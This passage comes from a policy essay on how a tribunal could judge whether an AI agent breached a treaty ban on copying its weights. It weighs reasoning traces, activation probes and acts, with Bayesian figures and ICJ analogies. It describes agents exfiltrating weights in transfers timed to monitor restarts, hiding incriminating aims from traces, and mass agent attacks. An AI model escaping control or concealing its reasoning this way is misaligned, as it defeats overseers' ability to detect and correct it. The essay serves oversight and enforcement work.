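When stated intent conflicts with benign outputs, as in the hypothetical dispute, the intent should outweigh the outputs in deciding whether to investigate, but not in deciding whether a breach occurred. A harmless record doesn't prove that the agent wasn't serious, since half of the guilty agents in the illustrative figures also leave one. But an agent breaches a ban on copying only by copying, and a ban on attempts only by taking a step toward copying, so stating an intention isn't enough to breach either.

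The weight of the benign record also depends on how thoroughly anyone has searched. Before an inspection, it may mean only that the main log lists one authorised job. Inspectors could check where the backup went, who can read it, and what other connections the agent made that week. Suppose that only 10% of guilty agents would still have a clean record after such a search, compared with 97% of innocent ones. If the search finds nothing, the 52% drops to about 18%. So the trace justifies a search, and an innocent developer has good reason to cooperate because the search may clear the agent.

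A temporary halt is reasonable if the agent is still running and can still reach outside servers. If it has already finished and nobody plans to run it again, a halt would achieve nothing, and the authority should just preserve the evidence.

### A stated aim with contrary activations

The silent deception probe doesn't really contradict the trace. A real conflict would arise if a probe indicated that the agent was writing fiction.

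The accuser has to prove the breach, so the developer doesn't have to prove that the passage was fiction. Just Security made a similar point about Myanmar, which had no legal burden to disprove genocidal intent but faced a tactical choice between explaining why the evidence didn't support that inference and accepting a higher risk that the Court would draw it. If testers have shown that a probe can tell fictional plans from real ones in the same snapshot, its result could make role-play a reasonable explanation, which should be enough to defeat a finding of breach. An untested probe adds nothing to the defence's case.

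The same result shouldn't stop an inspection. If a probe lowered the probability of a real plan from 52% to 15%, a court would have ample doubt, but few safety authorities would ignore a 15% chance of an escape attempt. Activations alone could justify closing the inquiry only if they made such a plan look very unlikely.

### A clean trace with a prohibited act

If a model's weights are on an outside server and its chain of thought shows no intent to copy them, the copying should outweigh the chain of thought. Under a rule that simply prohibits copying, the act alone is a breach, and the chain of thought matters only in choosing a remedy. Engineers would need to know, for instance, whether to fix a faulty backup script or a model that copied its weights deliberately.

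If the rule requires purpose, the clean trace is some evidence of innocence. With the illustrative figures, 40% of guilty runs and 99% of innocent ones lack the sentence, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.40. That is far too weak to outweigh the evidence from an act that innocent agents almost never perform. If the act is 1,000 times as common among guilty agents and the prior probability of guilt is 1 in 10, the probability of guilt is still about 93% when the probe also detects nothing.

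The ICJ relied largely on conduct and context to find genocidal intent in Myanmar's case, so a confession isn't essential. An adjudicator could assess an AI agent's intent the same way, by listing the innocent explanations for its behavior and checking what each leaves unexplained. A faulty backup script might explain one transfer to the wrong address, but not three days of small transfers, each sent when the network monitor was restarting.

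If the act would have needed written planning, the missing plan is mainly a reason to look for the rest of the record.

### A clean trace with incriminating activations

Here the only evidence of wrongdoing is a pattern of activations that somebody has to interpret. The illustrative probe raises an alarm in 70% of guilty runs and 5% of innocent ones, so an alarm is 14 times as likely in a guilty run. If the probe raises an alarm but the trace is clean and the outputs are benign, a starting probability of guilt of 1 in 10 rises only to about 24%, and one of 1 in 1,000 to about 0.3%.

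That can justify an inquiry, and in the first case an inspection. Although 24% is above the invented threshold for a halt, the authority should hesitate to order one unless the alarm recurs in repeated runs and a detector trained on different data also raises it. The 70% may also be far too high for an aim the model acquired in training.

Activations alone shouldn't support a finding of breach. An accused government can dispute a sentence in the chain of thought by pointing to its context or offering another reading, but it can dispute a probe score only by challenging the probe, which it may be unable to do without the weights and the training data. A halt or an inspection gives investigators a chance to look for stronger evidence. If the activations do reflect a plan, some evidence of it may turn up in files or test runs.

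### What gives a trace more weight

Five conditions would justify relying more on a trace. They affect different parts of the calculation, so strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another.

| Condition | What it changes |
|---|---|
| The text is authentic and raw | Reduces the chance that somebody planted or reworded the sentence |
| Nobody trained the model on its traces | Makes it less likely that a guilty agent has learned to leave out its aim |
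| The task needs written planning | Makes a clean trace more informative, and lets investigators check a plan against the actions |
| A causal test has linked the sentence to the act | Shows that the sentence was part of what produced the behaviour |
| The aim recurs across runs | Makes a chance remark less likely |

An accuser's first concern is whether the trace is authentic. In the illustrative dispute, if there were a 5% chance that somebody would plant the sentence in a trace that lacked it, the 52% figure would fall to about 16%. Training history matters more to a defence that relies on a clean trace.

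Repeated statements of intent are easy to overrate. If innocent agents state a harmful aim in 1% of runs and an agent states it in 12 of 20 reruns, chance is not a sensible explanation. But all 20 runs may share a prompt that invites the statement, in which case they should count as one piece of evidence. Investigators should vary the prompt, remove any shutdown notice, and check whether the agent still states the aim.

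An adjudicator should also separate what investigators found in a trace from what they concluded about it. Aceris Law reports that in the Myanmar case, the ICJ relied on facts gathered by UN investigators but gave no probative value to third parties' legal conclusions. According to EJIL: Talk!, the Court thought one UN body's methods were rigorous but was cautious about its findings because the body had used a lower standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe". An adjudicator could likewise accept a monitor's report as establishing that a sentence appears in 12 of 20 runs, but should give no independent weight to its conclusion that the model intended to escape. The report's writers should also state how sure they had to be before they called a passage suspicious.

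### Should final findings ignore traces?

There is a serious case for excluding traces from final findings and judging only acts, which would avoid three problems. First, admitting traces rewards developers for training models to keep incriminating reasoning out of them. Second, it is unfair, because a government whose developers keep readable traces would be easier to convict than one whose models write nothing, even if the second government's models were more dangerous. Third, the error rates used to decide how much weight a trace deserves go out of date with each new model.

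Excluding reasoning traces entirely would be a mistake, though, mainly because they can also clear an agent. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent's trace shows it dropping a plan to email a dataset's owner after another agent objected. A developer accused over a similar plan would want to submit a passage like that. Excluding traces would also make rules on attempts hard to enforce, because the acts involved often have an innocent use.

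Requiring corroboration would be better. Many American courts won't convict on a confession without some independent evidence of the crime. An adjudicator could likewise require evidence from outside the model pointing to the prohibited act, or a substantial step towards it, before finding a breach. The trace could then help establish purpose. The defence could use traces without corroboration, since it only has to raise a reasonable alternative explanation.

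Requiring corroboration should weaken, but not remove, developers' incentive to train alarming statements out of reasoning traces, because one such statement could no longer lead to a finding against a developer whose agents had done nothing. Some guilty agents will escape a finding as a result. That is already true of the ICJ's approach to genocide, which Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) described as designed to make such findings "institutionally rare". If findings of breach are rare, the earlier measures have to provide most of the protection.

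### Acting before the harm

Stolen weights are hard to recover, and conclusive proof that an agent is trying to escape may come only after it has escaped. Suppose a one-week halt costs $20 million but would prevent $5 billion in damage if the accusation is true. The probability needed to justify the halt falls from 10% to about 0.4%, so even the weaker version of the backup case, at 1%, would be enough to justify stopping the agent.

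International courts already act on less than full proof in urgent cases. The Gambia brought its case on 11 November 2019, and on 23 January 2020 the ICJ ordered measures to protect the Rohingya and preserve evidence. The judgment followed almost seven years later. The Court requires plausible rights and a real, imminent risk of irreparable harm to order such measures, but it doesn't first decide whether the accused state is guilty.

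Ten weeks would be much too slow for AI agents. In July, about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face within roughly a day after one agent found the credentials. The operator, or an inspector with standing authority, would have to halt the agents first, and a tribunal could review that decision afterwards.

Acting on slight suspicion would produce many false alarms. If a developer runs 100,000 innocent backup jobs a week and 1% of the traces contain the sentence, about 1,000 innocent agents will trigger a halt. Stopping each of them for a week would be impractical, so the first response should be brief and narrow, such as blocking that one agent's access to outside servers for an hour while someone reads the full trace. A longer halt should require a reason beyond the sentence, and should lapse unless an inspector renews it. Neither response should count as an admission or as evidence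 of a breach, or developers will resist measures they might otherwise have taken voluntarily.

An order to preserve evidence is even less burdensome and should come at the same time. It should cover the exact snapshot, the prompt, the seed, the tool records and the complete trace. The Hugging Face investigators couldn't run the main model, so they couldn't test the motive they reported. The ICJ found that Myanmar had breached the 2020 order to preserve evidence. A treaty could similarly make destroying a disputed snapshot a breach in itself, which would be much easier to prove than an agent's aim.

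### Deciding the backup dispute

The hypothetical treaty forbids agents from copying their own weights off authorised servers. No weights left those servers, so the adjudicator should find no breach, even if every condition in the table above is met and the agent meant exactly what it wrote in its trace.

Even if the treaty also prohibits attempts, the accuser should still lose. The authorised backup wasn't a step towards an unauthorised copy, unless an inspection shows that the agent had changed the backup's destination or arranged for someone outside to read it. On the illustrative figures, the probability that the agent was even pursuing the aim is about 52% at most, and only if investigators had a good reason to suspect this run before they read the trace. If the accuser found the sentence by searching a large archive, the probability is closer to 1%.

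The accuser should still get an inquiry. At 52% it should also get an inspection, with the agent cut off from outside servers until the inspectors have finished. They should trace the backup, then rerun the preserved snapshot with and without the sentence. If the agent often copies its weights in these simulated runs, the operator shouldn't redeploy that model with access to outside servers until somebody has fixed the problem. The past backup would still not be a breach. If the agent almost never copies its weights, and the inspectors have found nothing else, the authority should lift the halt.

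The result would be different if the treaty required states to investigate credible warnings of an escape attempt. According to Akin, the ICJ held in Myanmar's case that states must investigate when there are reasonable grounds to suspect a prohibited act, and that the investigation must be prompt, thorough, effective, independent and impartial. A genuine sentence in which an agent proposes to copy out its weights could well provide such grounds. If a regulator had received that trace and done nothing, the state could have breached this duty even though the backup was harmless and the probe never raised an alarm.
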